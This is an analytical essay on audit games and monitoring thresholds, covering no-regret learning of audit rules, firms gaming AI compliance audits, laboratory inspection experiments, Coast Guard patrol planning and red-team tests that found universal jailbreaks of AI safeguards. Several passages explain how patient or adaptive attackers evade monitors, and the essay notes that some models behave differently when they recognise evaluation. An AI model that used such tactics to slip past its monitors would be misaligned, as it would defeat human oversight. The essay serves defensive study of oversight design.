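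This error is especially likely to favor new or complicated rules. A red team that has spent months attacking fixed thresholds may know little about attacking a random mixture of monitors, so the mixture will look safer than it is. Testing every rule for the same number of hours is still unfair if one rule takes longer to understand.

The inequality also suggests how to allocate limited testing. Since g(x\*) is never negative, the designer's error is at most g(x̂), the loss that the red team misses under the chosen rule. After a first round of tests, the red team should therefore put most of its remaining effort into attacking the rule with the lowest measured loss. If that rule's measured loss rises above the runner-up's, the red team turns to the runner-up. The designer stops when the rule under heavy attack still has the lowest measured loss. Weak tests of the rejected rules do no harm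 at that point, because stronger tests could only raise those rules' measured losses.

Comparing different red teams can show that g(x̂) is large, though no test reveals its exact value. If one training run finds an attack that increases the designer's loss by 10 more than any attack the other runs found, each of those runs underestimated the worst-case loss by at least 10. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that g(x̂) is small, because programs trained in the same way, or people with the same background, may all overlook the same attack.

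## Learning a threshold over repeated rounds

The methods so far compute a rule in advance, from estimates of the payoffs and of how common violations are. A company that audits every day can correct these estimates as it goes, but the attacker can learn too. If the attacker can send harmless test payments and see which ones the monitor flags, it can find a fixed threshold between 0 and 100 in seven tests, because each test halves the remaining range. If the threshold is random, the attacker can learn only its probabilities. But if the designer adjusts those probabilities from experience, the attacker can influence them, because its behaviour is part of the designer's data.

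### Three rounds with three thresholds

*Regret* is the designer's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Under a *no-regret* method, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The example here uses rewards from 1 to 5, a penalty of 2.5, and false alarms that add 9.5F to the designer's loss. The designer considers only thresholds 3, 4 and 5, and loses the following amounts with each threshold against each attack.

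| Attack | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.88 | 3.95 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 2.45 | 4.29 |
| 5 | 4.88 | 3.45 | 2.79 |

A standard no-regret method starts by assigning each threshold the same probability. After each round, the designer multiplies each threshold's probability by e^(−0.5 × its loss) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The attacker knows the current probabilities but not which threshold will be drawn, and chooses its best response.

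| Round | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 | Attack | Designer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 5 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.347 | 0.483 | 4 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.556 | 0.310 | 3 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.457 | 0.355 | | |

By round 4 the probabilities are close to the equilibrium mixture of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The designer has lost 10.88 in total. Using threshold 4 every time, the designer would have lost 9.85 against the same three attacks, so the regret is 1.03. To bring the average regret close to zero, the designer has to use smaller steps over more rounds.

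The equilibrium mixture never loses more than 3.47 a round on average, so for any sequence of attacks, at least one of its three thresholds would have had an average loss of 3.47 or less. A no-regret designer's average loss therefore ends up at most slightly above 3.47, even if the designer never works out the equilibrium.

The comparison with threshold 4 is somewhat unfair because it holds the attacks fixed. If the designer had used threshold 4 in every round, the attacker would have taken 3 each time and the designer would have lost 11.85. *Stackelberg regret* is the designer's actual loss minus the loss under the best fixed rule, allowing for the attacker's response to that rule. Here the best rule is the equilibrium mixture, under which the designer would lose 10.41 over three rounds, so the Stackelberg regret is 0.48.

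When the game is not zero-sum, the choice of benchmark can determine whether the designer audits at all. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a police chief who chooses between high and low inspection. Low inspection gives the chief a slightly higher payoff if drivers speed, 0.2 against 0.19, and a clearly higher one if they don't, 1 against 0.7. Any method that minimises ordinary regret therefore settles on low inspection, drivers speed, and the chief gets 0.2. If the chief instead commits to high inspection 20% of the time, speeding is no longer better for drivers than obeying the limit, and the chief gets 0.94. A company that learns only from past losses could make the same mistake and gradually stop auditing.

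### When the designer sees only its own payoff

The update in the example needs the loss of every threshold, including the two that the designer did not use. EXP3, a standard learning method, needs only the loss of the threshold actually used, which it divides by the probability of using that threshold. If the designer draws threshold 4 in the first round and loses 3.45, it records a loss of 3.45 / (1/3) = 10.35 for threshold 4 and zero for the others. These estimates are right on average, since the designer uses each threshold a third of the time, but they are very noisy. With the same step size of 0.5, this one draw would cut the probability of threshold 4 from 33% to 0.3%, while a step size of 0.05 would cut it to 23%.

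Das and colleagues use EXP3 for their game with many agents who may misreport, where the designer does not know how common each type of agent is and the mix of types may change every round. Their equalised audit vectors depend on the payments and penalties but not on the mix, so the designer can list about 2m² candidate vectors for m types in advance and only has to learn which one works best. With n agents and T rounds, the Stackelberg regret is at most of order n√(T m² log m).

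This can be slow. If the constant omitted from the formula is 1, it takes about 23,000 rounds with ten types to bring the average regret per agent down to 0.1. At one round a day, that is 63 years. The bound covers the worst case, and a real designer may learn faster, but such a long worst case is a reason to start with few risk categories.

The method also needs a small margin to avoid ties. A fixed margin would add a small loss for the designer in every round, so Das and colleagues halve the margin each round, which keeps the total loss bounded. After 20 rounds the margin is about a millionth of its original size, too small to allow for agents' miscalculations, so a company would probably stop shrinking it much earlier.

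Das and colleagues assume that the designer observes its own payoff after each round. This is a strong assumption because the payoff includes the harm from false reports that no audit exposed. A benefits agency, for example, would not know the amount of that harm when a round ends.

### Learning one number per attacker

Roussillon and Loiseau's *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* addresses a different problem. A designer may face a million kinds of action and cannot learn a separate flagging probability for each, so the paper's designer learns only a limit G_i on each attacker type's average payoff.

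In the example with five rewards, there is one type and one limit G, which must lie between 2.5 and 5. After the action at step t, the designer updates G as follows:

- if the action was an attack, lower G by 1/√t;
- if it was innocent but worth more than G to an attacker, raise G by 0.2/√t, where 0.2 is the false-alarm loss of 0.5 divided by the penalty of 2.5;
- otherwise, leave G unchanged.

If G starts at 4 and the first action is an attack, G falls to 3. An innocent action worth 4 at the fourth step would raise G by 0.1. Over time, attacks lower G faster than innocent actions raise it, and G settles at its equilibrium value of 2.5.

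After 10,000 actions, Roussillon and Loiseau's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.04 on the average regret per action in this example, however many kinds of action there are. If the designer learned a million separate probabilities instead, the limit would be over 5,000, which is useless because the designer can't lose more than 5 on any action.

The method needs more feedback than EXP3. After every action, the designer must learn whether it was innocent and, if not, which type of attacker took it. The designer must also know what each action is worth to each type. The method assumes that attackers make their best response to the current rule in every round.

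### Violations that nobody labels

In most organisations, an action gets a reliable label only if someone audits it, so a missed theft looks the same as an innocent payment. In Roussillon and Loiseau's update, a missed attack should lower G, but if the designer counts it as innocent, G stays the same or rises. Suppose the designer labels only flagged actions correctly and treats the rest as innocent. If the attacker always takes the smallest of its equally good options, G rises from 2.5 to about 4. The designer records few attacks, so the rule becomes more lenient, and even fewer attacks are labelled correctly.

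The remedy is to audit some low-scoring actions at random. In the invoice example, a threshold of 60 flags 200 of 10,000 payments a day, which uses all 200 audits. The company could audit a random 90% of the flagged payments, which still makes large thefts unattractive, and use the other 20 audits on payments that score below 60. Each of the 9,800 unflagged payments then has a 1 in 490 chance of being audited, so the company counts every theft found this way as about 490 thefts in its estimate.

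Such estimates take a long time to become precise. After 100 days the company will have done 2,000 random audits. If they find no thefts, the 95% upper limit on missed thefts is still about 15 a day.

Auditing more often just below the threshold would help, because an adaptive thief is likely to be there. It would reduce the size of each theft, but it would also move the thief to lower scores, where the company gets almost no labels. About 100 payments a day score between 50 and 59. If the company uses 15 of its 20 spare audits on them, a theft of 59 has a 15% chance of an audit and earns 59 − 15 = 44. The thief does better to take 49, because payments that score below 50 share the remaining five audits, which gives each theft of 49 a 1 in 1,940 chance of an audit. A thief who took 49 every day would face an audit about once in five years.

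A company can also learn about violations it missed from outside sources. Blocki and colleagues note that hospitals do so through government audits and patient complaints. These reports come late and cover only violations that someone outside notices, so they can supplement random audits but not replace them.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies how fast a designer can learn from its own audits. The designer is a lender that checks several kinds of claim, such as income or assets, and does not know how much each applicant would gain by faking. If applicants' gains are spread smoothly and each applicant can fake only one kind of claim, regret over T rounds grows as √T. If groups of applicants share the same gain, the designer's payoff jumps at each group's deterrence point. The designer then has to find the best jump, and regret grows as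 T^(2/3) for one kind of claim. Ignoring constants, reducing average regret to 1% takes 10,000 rounds in the first case and a million in the second.

Adjusting audit probabilities in small steps can fail when applicants can fake either of two claims, because the lender must audit both claims often enough to deter them. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's examples, the share of applicants deterred is p₁ × p₂, the product of the two audit probabilities. Suppose the lender's payoff is this share minus 0.3 times the sum of the probabilities. At 0.2 and 0.2, the payoff is 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08, and raising one probability to 0.3 lowers it to −0.09. A lender who tries small changes one at a time would conclude that auditing isn't worthwhile, although auditing every claim of both kinds would yield 0.4.

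Even these results assume that the designer learns in each round whether the applicant was deterred, but an auditor who misses a false claim doesn't learn this.

### Twelve rounds of auditing a firm's AI

Regulators face a version of the same problem when a firm reports repeatedly on its own AI system. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, model this as a Stackelberg game over T rounds between an auditor and a firm. Their motivation is the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, which require continuing reports from some firms. The auditor commits to a policy for choosing which rounds to audit. In each round, the firm reports a fairness measure between 0 and 1 and the number of people used to calculate it.

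In an audited round, the auditor learns the true value and flags the report if the two differ by more than a threshold that allows for sampling error. When the true value is near 0.5, the threshold is 0.031 for a sample of 1,000 people and 0.098 for a sample of 100.

Burnat and Davidson simulated 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The next table shows how many rounds passed before the auditor flagged a firm that overstated its figure by 0.05 in one of three ways.

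| Audit policy | Overstates every round | Also cuts its sample to 100 | Overstates only in unaudited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth round only | 5 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2 | Never | Never |
| Four rounds drawn at random | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, minimum sample 500 | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4 | Never | Never |

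A firm that cuts its sample size escapes detection because the threshold widens from 0.031 to 0.098. Auditing every round would not help. A minimum sample size catches the firm at the first audit, but an honest firm with fewer than 500 users would fail every time.

Compared with auditing every third round, the policy that reacts to suspicion halves one measure of harm from constant overstatement, from 400 to 200. This measure multiplies the gap in each unaudited round by the number of people in the report and adds up the results. But the reactive policy also does eight audits instead of four, because it checks every remaining round after its first finding.

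Auditing a firm more when suspicion rises can still reduce the total number of audits if the firm responds to the threat. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models providers of AI computation who put up a stake. In one example, the stake is so small that no constant audit rate deters cheating, but a rate that rises with a suspicion score does. An honest provider's score falls to zero, so the designer only has to audit it at a low basic rate.

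The last column of Burnat and Davidson's table follows from the assumption that the firm sees the whole schedule in advance, even when it is supposedly random. The firm reports honestly whenever an audit is due. If the auditor drew four of the 12 rounds in secret, a firm that overstated in one round would escape 67% of the time. A firm that overstated in three rounds would escape 25% of the time, and one that did so in eight rounds would escape 0.2% of the time. Burnat and Davidson expect secret draws to help in this way but did not simulate them.

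The simulations also included a firm that makes five estimates each round and reports the highest. With audits every third round, the auditor flags this firm after 2.7 rounds on average. But a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate per audit wrongly flags an honest firm at least once over four audits in about 17% of simulations. Raising the threshold to reduce that 17% to about 5% delays detection to 4.2 rounds.

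Burnat and Davidson chose the simulation's settings to match summary figures from published audits of the Digital Services Act's database of moderation decisions, but the simulation uses no real reports. The firms follow fixed strategies instead of making best responses, and they don't change their behavior after an alarm. None of the five policies learns a threshold, so the results show weaknesses in audit schedules but don't test the no-regret methods.

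### Patient and changing attackers

An attacker who expects the designer to learn may behave well at first. In the example with three thresholds, suppose nobody attacks for 100 rounds. The only losses in those rounds come from false alarms, so threshold 4 builds up 66.5 more loss than threshold 5, and the designer ends up using threshold 5 almost every time. The attacker then starts taking 4. Each attack adds 1.84 more loss under threshold 5 than under threshold 4, so it takes about 36 attacks before the designer is again equally likely to use either threshold.

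The attacker earns at most 36 × 4 = 144 during this time. It could have earned at least 2.5 a round, or 340 in total, by attacking in all 136 rounds. Waiting doesn't help the attacker here because the regret guarantee limits the total loss over all rounds. Waiting can help if a late violation is worth far more than the early ones, for example if an AI agent gets access to the full customer database only in its second year. A designer can guard against this by setting a minimum probability for each strict threshold. Keeping thresholds 3 and 4 at 10% each would add about 0.28 to the loss in every quiet round and limit the attacker to 3.5 per attack instead of 4.

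Ebrahimi and Franceschetti warn that agents who return round after round could fake less to mislead the designer. They point to an existing remedy, delaying the feedback the learning method uses. An attacker who cares less about later rounds than earlier ones then gains little from misleading the method. The delay does nothing against an attacker willing to wait as long as necessary.

In Blocki and colleagues' model, the attacker's memory limits what a designer can achieve. They define a *k-adaptive* attacker as one that adapts to what it has seen but starts afresh after a fixed number of rounds, as when one temporary employee replaces another. A no-regret method exists against such attackers, and it does not require the designer to know their payoffs. The method is slow, because halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. In general, no efficient method exists unless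 a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Blocki and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee low regret against an attacker who remembers everything. For example, an employee might decide, based on the first week's audits, whether to steal for the next ten years. If the company audited too little that week, it can't go back and try a stricter rule on the same employee.

The guarantees also weaken when attackers change during the period. Suppose the attacker takes 4 in the first half of the year and 5 in the second. Threshold 4 is the best fixed choice and loses 2.95 a round, but switching to threshold 5 for the second half would lose only 2.62. A designer with no regret could still miss that improvement. Das and colleagues' method has the same limit because it lets the mix of agents change every round but compares the designer with the best single audit vector.

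*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) cites a stronger negative result for repeated Stackelberg games in which the circumstances vary from round to round. No method can guarantee low regret if an adversary chooses those circumstances, though low regret is possible if either the circumstances or the agents are random. When a company replaces its AI model during the year, the change is neither random nor chosen by an adversary. The company can restart the learning method with each new model, but it must then repeat the high-regret early rounds, and a company that updates its model every few weeks may never finish them.

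## How the models compare with experiments, field use and red-teaming

Audit games make at least three testable predictions. A well-chosen random rule should hold an attacker to a lower payoff than any fixed rule with the same number of audits, except in games where one fixed rule is best against every attack policy. Attackers who face the optimal random rule should spread over several violations, because those violations are worth the same to them. If the designer does not announce a rule, a higher penalty should reduce inspections but not change the violation rate, as in the game between solver and auditor.

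### Theft and inspection in the laboratory

The prediction about penalties is the easiest to test with people. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran two experiments with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors. They kept these roles for 30 rounds, and in each round a computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors.

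A theft gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. Each inspector watched one inspectee and could spend 5 points on an inspection. If there had been a theft, the inspection always revealed it and the inspector earned 10 points. The penalty for a detected thief rose from 6 to 25 points midway through the first experiment and fell from 25 to 6 midway through the second.

In equilibrium, inspectees steal with probability 5/10 = 50%, because at that rate the average reward from an inspection equals its cost. Inspectors inspect with probability 5/6 = 83% when the penalty is low and 5/25 = 20% when it is high. The table compares these predictions with the observed rates, shown as the range covering the middle half of the rounds.

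| Experiment and penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, penalty 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| First, penalty 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Second, penalty 6 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Second, penalty 25 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The higher penalty reduced inspection by 10 to 17 percentage points, measured from the middle of each range, far less than the 63 the theory predicts. Theft fell by about 20 points in both experiments, contrary to the prediction that a penalty affects only the inspectors.

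Neither side came close to a best response. In the first experiment, inspectors checked about 52% of the time at the low penalty, so a theft earned an average of 1.9 points (5 − 0.52 × 6), but inspectees passed up about 40% of their chances to steal. At the high penalty, a theft lost an average of 3.9 points, but inspectees still stole about 40% of the time. In the second experiment, the expected penalty at the higher level was about two and a half times the gain, but inspectees stole nearly half the time.

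An organisation that meets the deterrence condition should therefore not expect people to stop committing violations. The experiment is a harsh test of that condition, because participants had to infer the inspection rate from their own rounds, and each learned only what the people in their own group had done. Some may have stolen because others had stolen from them. Announcing the rule might have deterred more theft, but these experiments did not include an announced rule.

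People also differed more than the equilibrium suggests. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, if an average inspectee would steal half the time, one who was a standard deviation more inclined to steal would do so about 75% of the time. So a violation rate of 50% can come from a mix of people who mostly steal and people who mostly don't. In that case, it makes sense to audit people more often if they have a record of violations, even though the equilibrium model gives no reason to.

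Rauhut and Junker then simulated players whose decisions combined calculation with random noise. Without noise, the rates of theft and inspection swung widely but averaged out to the equilibrium, so penalties changed only the inspection rate. When noise made up about half of each decision, the simulated rates came close to the real participants' rates. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their rationality is limited. However, they chose the share of noise to fit the same data, and random choice pulls every rate towards 50%, which was also the predicted theft rate. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that people reason imperfectly than that this model correctly describes how they reason.

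*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same pattern, also from 196 participants and probably from the same experiment. It adds that people learn only slowly in inspection games. If employees are equally slow, a company that changes its audit rule every few weeks may never see how they respond once they have adapted.

### Rewarding the inspectors

Another odd feature of the equilibrium is that a larger reward for catching a thief should reduce theft without increasing inspection, because inspectees steal just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 participants. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspectors also responded to their own reward by inspecting more, which the theory does not predict.

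In the game between solver and auditor, the auditor's reward affects only the solver's behaviour. But if human auditors behave like the inspectors in Rauhut's experiment, paying them more for catches would also make them check more, which is encouraging for a company.

*Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports an experiment on the effects of fines and bonuses in an inspection game. Standard theory predicts that fining violators deters violations, while paying bonuses to people who comply encourages violations. The formula from the solver-auditor game shows how this can happen. The solver behaved 75% of the time when a catch earned the auditor 10, an audit cost 1 and auditing an honest answer cost a further 2.

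Suppose the auditor must also pay a bonus of 1 to every honest solver it audits. Auditing honest answers then costs more, so the auditor needs more misbehaviour to justify checking, and honest behaviour falls to 9/13 = 69%. If instead the auditor keeps an extra fine of 2 from each violator, honest behaviour rises to 11/14 = 79%. Fines were effective in the laboratory, but in Rauhut and Junker's theory they have no effect, because the inspectors received a fixed reward for a catch, whatever the thief lost. Whether a fine should deter in equilibrium therefore depends partly on whether the inspector gains from it.

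### Attackers who sometimes choose badly

The *quantal-response* model describes an attacker who chooses better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(λ × the option's average payoff),

where λ measures how closely the attacker follows payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, the attacker picks the better one 62% of the time at λ = 0.5, 82% at 1.5 and 98% at 4.

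*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) used the quantal-response model to plan Coast Guard patrols. It cites a 2011 study by Yang and colleagues in which people played the attacker in security games, and the model predicted their choices better than competing models did. This result is relevant to the prediction that attackers spread over violations of equal value, because a quantal-response attacker does the same, although it also sometimes chooses options that the equilibrium attacker never would.

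The example with five rewards shows how such errors change the benefit of a random threshold. The best fixed threshold was 4, and the optimal mixture used 3, 4 and 5. The designer's average loss includes false alarms.

| λ | Loss with threshold 4 | Loss with the optimal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 2.95 | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.19 | 3.21 |
| 1.5 | 3.56 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 3.87 | 3.45 |
| Best response | 3.95 | 3.47 |

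Randomising the threshold saves 0.48 per attack against an attacker who never errs. It saves 0.20 at λ = 1.5, but at λ = 0.5 the fixed threshold does very slightly better. An experiment with careless attackers could therefore find no benefit from random thresholds even if the theory is right about careful ones. Randomising is the safer choice against an attacker of unknown skill, since in the table it gives up at most 0.12 and can save 0.48.

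The values of λ do not carry over from one game to another, because they depend on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. A designer would have to estimate λ from choices that attackers made in the same kind of game.

### Airports and air marshals

The best-known field uses of these models are in protecting physical targets. At Los Angeles International Airport, police used a system called ARMOR to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service used another, IRIS, to schedule marshals on international flights. Both systems compute a Stackelberg commitment on the assumption that the attacker calculates perfectly. Neither assumes that the game is zero-sum, because a terrorist might, for example, welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

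The public evidence that these systems work comes mainly from their developers. In Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), Milind Tambe, one of the developers, called the systems successful and said that all of them were still in use and spreading to more locations, but that he could not go into detail about how they worked. By then a company run by his former students had taken over ARMOR. Continued use shows that the agencies found the schedules workable, but they may have kept the systems for reasons other than effectiveness, and Tambe did not compare the results with what would have happened without them.

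Kim and colleagues, who include Tambe, write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. They cite two benefit-cost studies from 2020 and do not split the figure between the airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard. Such a saving can come from using staff more efficiently as well as from preventing attacks, so it is weak evidence that attackers changed their behaviour.

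### How PROTECT plans a patrol

The Coast Guard's system, PROTECT, has the most detailed public evaluation. The Coast Guard has used it in the Port of Boston since April 2011 to decide when patrols start, where they go and what crews do there. An and colleagues describe the method in enough detail to compare it with the audit game.

1. Risk analysts assign each target a value, based on economic damage and loss of life.
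2. Nearby targets form patrol areas, nine in Boston. The program lists the possible patrols, each of which starts and ends at the base and fits within a time limit.
3. Each activity in an area has a probability of stopping an attack there, and longer activities have higher probabilities. A target's coverage is the average of these probabilities over the random choice of patrol. It corresponds to the detection probability in an audit game with imperfect audits.
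4. The program finds the patrol probabilities that give the Coast Guard the highest average payoff against a quantal-response attacker, then draws the actual schedule.

An and colleagues treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity. They had no attack data from which to estimate λ. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random and one with λ = 4 nearly always chose a single target, so they took 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range. They then computed the best patrols for different values of λ and tested each against attackers spread evenly over that range. The patrols computed for λ = 1.5 had the highest average payoff.

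In simulations, these patrols did better throughout that range than patrols designed for a perfectly calculating attacker, so the plan tolerates a wrong estimate of λ. The simulations do not test whether terrorists follow the quantal-response model, because the simulated attackers were programmed to follow it.

An and colleagues also simulated mistakes in carrying out the plan, with each target's coverage off by up to 0.1 or 0.2. The quantal-response patrols then did better at every λ they tried, including values outside the plausible range. They attribute this to the fact that a plan for a perfect attacker leaves many targets equally attractive, so almost any mistake will expose one of them.

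The same thing can happen in the audit game. With 0.6 audits a day, the company audited payments with probability 0.378 and exports with probability 0.222, which held the attacker's payoff to 2.44. Suppose each probability is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal chances, and the attacker can see which. The attacker's best payoff is then 4.44 if payments get too few audits, 4.05 if only exports do, and 2 if neither does, because the attacker turns to the file edit. The average is 3.73. The errors cancel out over time, but the attacker still gains from them because it can choose a target when that target gets too few audits.

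### What the Coast Guard measured

An and colleagues report two before-and-after comparisons from Boston, the first of which looks at the patrols themselves. Before PROTECT, the crews' schedules had a clear weekly pattern, with a peak on one day and few patrols on another. High-value areas got more visits than other areas on some days and fewer on others. After PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. This comparison measures a change in the designer's behaviour, which removed a weakness that anyone watching the port could have exploited.

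The second comparison used a red team, the Coast Guard's Adversarial Perspective Team, which plays the part of attackers linked to al-Qaeda, based on their known aims, skills and resources. The team judged that the patrols deterred such attackers better after the change than before, but An and colleagues give no figures. A judgment of how a terrorist would see the patrols is weaker evidence than repeated attempts to get past them would be.

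The evaluation did not compare the port with a similar one that lacked PROTECT. Besides changing the schedules, the project grouped targets into new patrol areas and led the Coast Guard to define new activities for each one. At the same time, the mock attackers gave crews better guidance on how to patrol. An and colleagues credit both PROTECT and this guidance for the improvement in patrols. Even if the new schedules caused all of the improvement, a simple lottery that favoured valuable areas, which nobody tested in the port, might also have removed the quiet day.

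The Coast Guard also had no documented reports of illicit activity in the port before PROTECT, but crews reported more of it afterwards, with no increase in resources. An and colleagues count this as support for the model. The additional reports may reflect better detection, but they could also come from crews who had new instructions about what to look for. The patrols are meant to deter, so if they succeeded, there would eventually be fewer incidents to report.

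Counting attacks would not have shown whether the patrols worked, either. If terrorists attempted an attack on the port once every ten years on average, any given year would have a 90% chance of passing without one, whatever the patrols did. An audit team that watches thousands of AI agents, however, may see enough violations to compare two rules.

The deployment did produce useful evidence about how people react to random schedules. One user complained that the system was not random because it kept sending crews to the same area. That area was far more valuable than the ones they seldom visited, so the optimal mixture included it more often. Another user noticed that no patrol in a 60-day test had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and suspected a fault. When 60 start times are drawn evenly from 24 hours, an average of about two hours are never chosen. An and colleagues had to explain probability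 in a lay briefing to keep users' trust. An auditor who distrusts a random draw may override it, and the attacker then faces a more predictable rule than the one the designer computed.

*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, a later journal article, also states that the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success. The Coast Guard was the customer and had access to data it could not publish, so its assessment is stronger evidence than the developers' opinion alone. However, it does not separate the benefit of game-theoretic randomising from the benefit of planning patrols more carefully.

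### Red teams against AI safeguards

Unlike the patrol evaluations, tests of AI safeguards include an opponent who really tries to get through. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of one does less harm.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. Its researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found one in every system they tested, though the expert time required is increasing for certain models and categories of request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, from minutes in earlier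 tests to several hours. Protection also varies between companies, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

These results fit the warning that layers can fail together. If three safeguards each missed 20% of attacks and their errors were independent, only 0.8% of attacks would pass all three. A technique that works across many kinds of request suggests that the errors are far from independent, at least for attacks by experts. Multiplying the layers' separately measured miss rates would then greatly overstate the protection.

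The extra effort still matters, because in an audit game the time an attack takes lowers the attacker's payoff just as a penalty does. But an attacker who finds a universal technique spends that time only once. If a search that used to take 10 minutes now takes 400, an attacker who uses the result 100 times spends 4 minutes per use. The increase therefore deters a curious amateur much more than someone who plans many violations or can share the result with others. The measured effort is also an upper bound on the effort required, since a more skilled team might have needed less.

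The institute's headline results include the number of systems broken and the hours of work, but not how much harmless use the safeguards blocked. A developer can make a safeguard harder to break by blocking more of everything, so without the false-alarm rate F, nobody can tell whether a 40-fold increase came from a better monitor or from a stricter threshold on the same monitor.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's auto mode have the opposite gap. They include both F and the miss rate M, but M was measured on violations from ordinary use that nobody had designed to evade the monitor. An audit designer needs both error rates measured under attack, and each of these two evaluations supplies only part of that.

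### Four assumptions the tests do not share

Audit games usually assume that both players know the payoffs, the attacker finds its best option, detection rates stay the same, and the designer can impose the penalty. The table shows how far each kind of test meets these assumptions.

| Assumption | Laboratory games | PROTECT in Boston | UK tests of AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs | The experimenters set them | Risk analysts estimated them | The headline results do not use payoffs |
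| Full search by the attacker | Only two options, steal or not | A team judged deterrence from an attacker's viewpoint | Experts searched for up to several hours |
| Stable detection rates | An inspection always revealed a theft | The planners assumed a rate for each activity | Protection varied between systems and over time |
| Enforceable penalty | A loss of points, worth real money | An estimated loss to the attacker from failure | Lost time only |

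The failed prediction about penalties is more telling because the laboratory games meet most of the models' assumptions. Participants had two options and fixed payoffs, yet they did not settle at the equilibrium. Human attackers who face thousands of possible violations and uncertain payoffs seem even less likely to settle there. An automated attacker might come closer because it can try far more options, but the experiments with people provide no evidence on this.

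The assumption that payoffs are known is hardest to defend for AI systems. The analysts in Boston could at least start from a list of physical targets. Kim and colleagues warn that the tasks given to language models are open-ended, and that some failures appear only when models interact, so the payoffs may shift quickly. They also consider attack records from red-teaming too limited, for now, for a reliable model of the attacker. A designer can still compute a rule for several plausible sets of payoffs and check how much its performance varies. An and colleagues did this for the patrols by adding noise to the payoffs.

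The UK tests found a way past every system, so an incomplete search does not weaken the finding that all of them were vulnerable. An incomplete search would matter if a company used the same team to choose between two audit rules, because the red-team bound holds only if the team comes close to the worst case for each rule. The mock attackers in Boston judged the patrols without this kind of search, so their favourable assessment does not bound the Coast Guard's loss.

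Detection rates for AI systems change with the model as well as with the attacker. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability, so a designer cannot assume that a monitor will be equally accurate on a new model. Kim and colleagues add that some models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and argue for continuous oversight in place of a single test. The value of M measured before deployment is therefore an estimate, and an audit rule needs random audits to correct it regularly.

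A red-team member who fails loses some time and tries again. The UK tests therefore resemble the game in which nothing deters the attacker, and they provide little evidence about employees who could lose their jobs. In the laboratory experiments, each detected theft led to an immediate loss, so the results may overstate how well penalties work against outsiders whom a company cannot identify or punish.

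### Random against fixed thresholds on an AI system

No published test appears to have compared an equilibrium random threshold with a carefully tuned fixed one on an AI system. The closest work covers only part of this comparison. Lisý and colleagues compared the two kinds of threshold, but used error curves from a network intrusion detector and computed attack strategies. Agarwal and colleagues trained an AI solver and auditor against each other but did not test a threshold in deployment. Kim and colleagues propose security games for AI oversight and call for testbeds to try them on.

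*MEMSAD* (2026) models the choice of threshold for a detector that protects an AI agent's memory as a Stackelberg game, and tests detectors against attacks. In its proof that the game has an equilibrium, the designer chooses one fixed threshold to minimise the attacks' success rate. Because that objective has no term for false alarms, a stricter threshold can never hurt the designer. The strictest threshold allowed is therefore always optimal, and the designer has no reason to randomise.

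In the experiments, a combination of three detectors reduced the success rate to zero against all three attacks tested. *MEMSAD* presents this as the defender's ideal equilibrium, in which the attacker's best response gains nothing. Testing three attacks doesn't establish that, because a fourth might succeed. The result does show that a fixed combination can stop known attacks, so any test of random thresholds would have to include such a combination among the fixed rules it compares them with. Compared with only a single badly tuned threshold, almost any random mixture of thresholds could look better.
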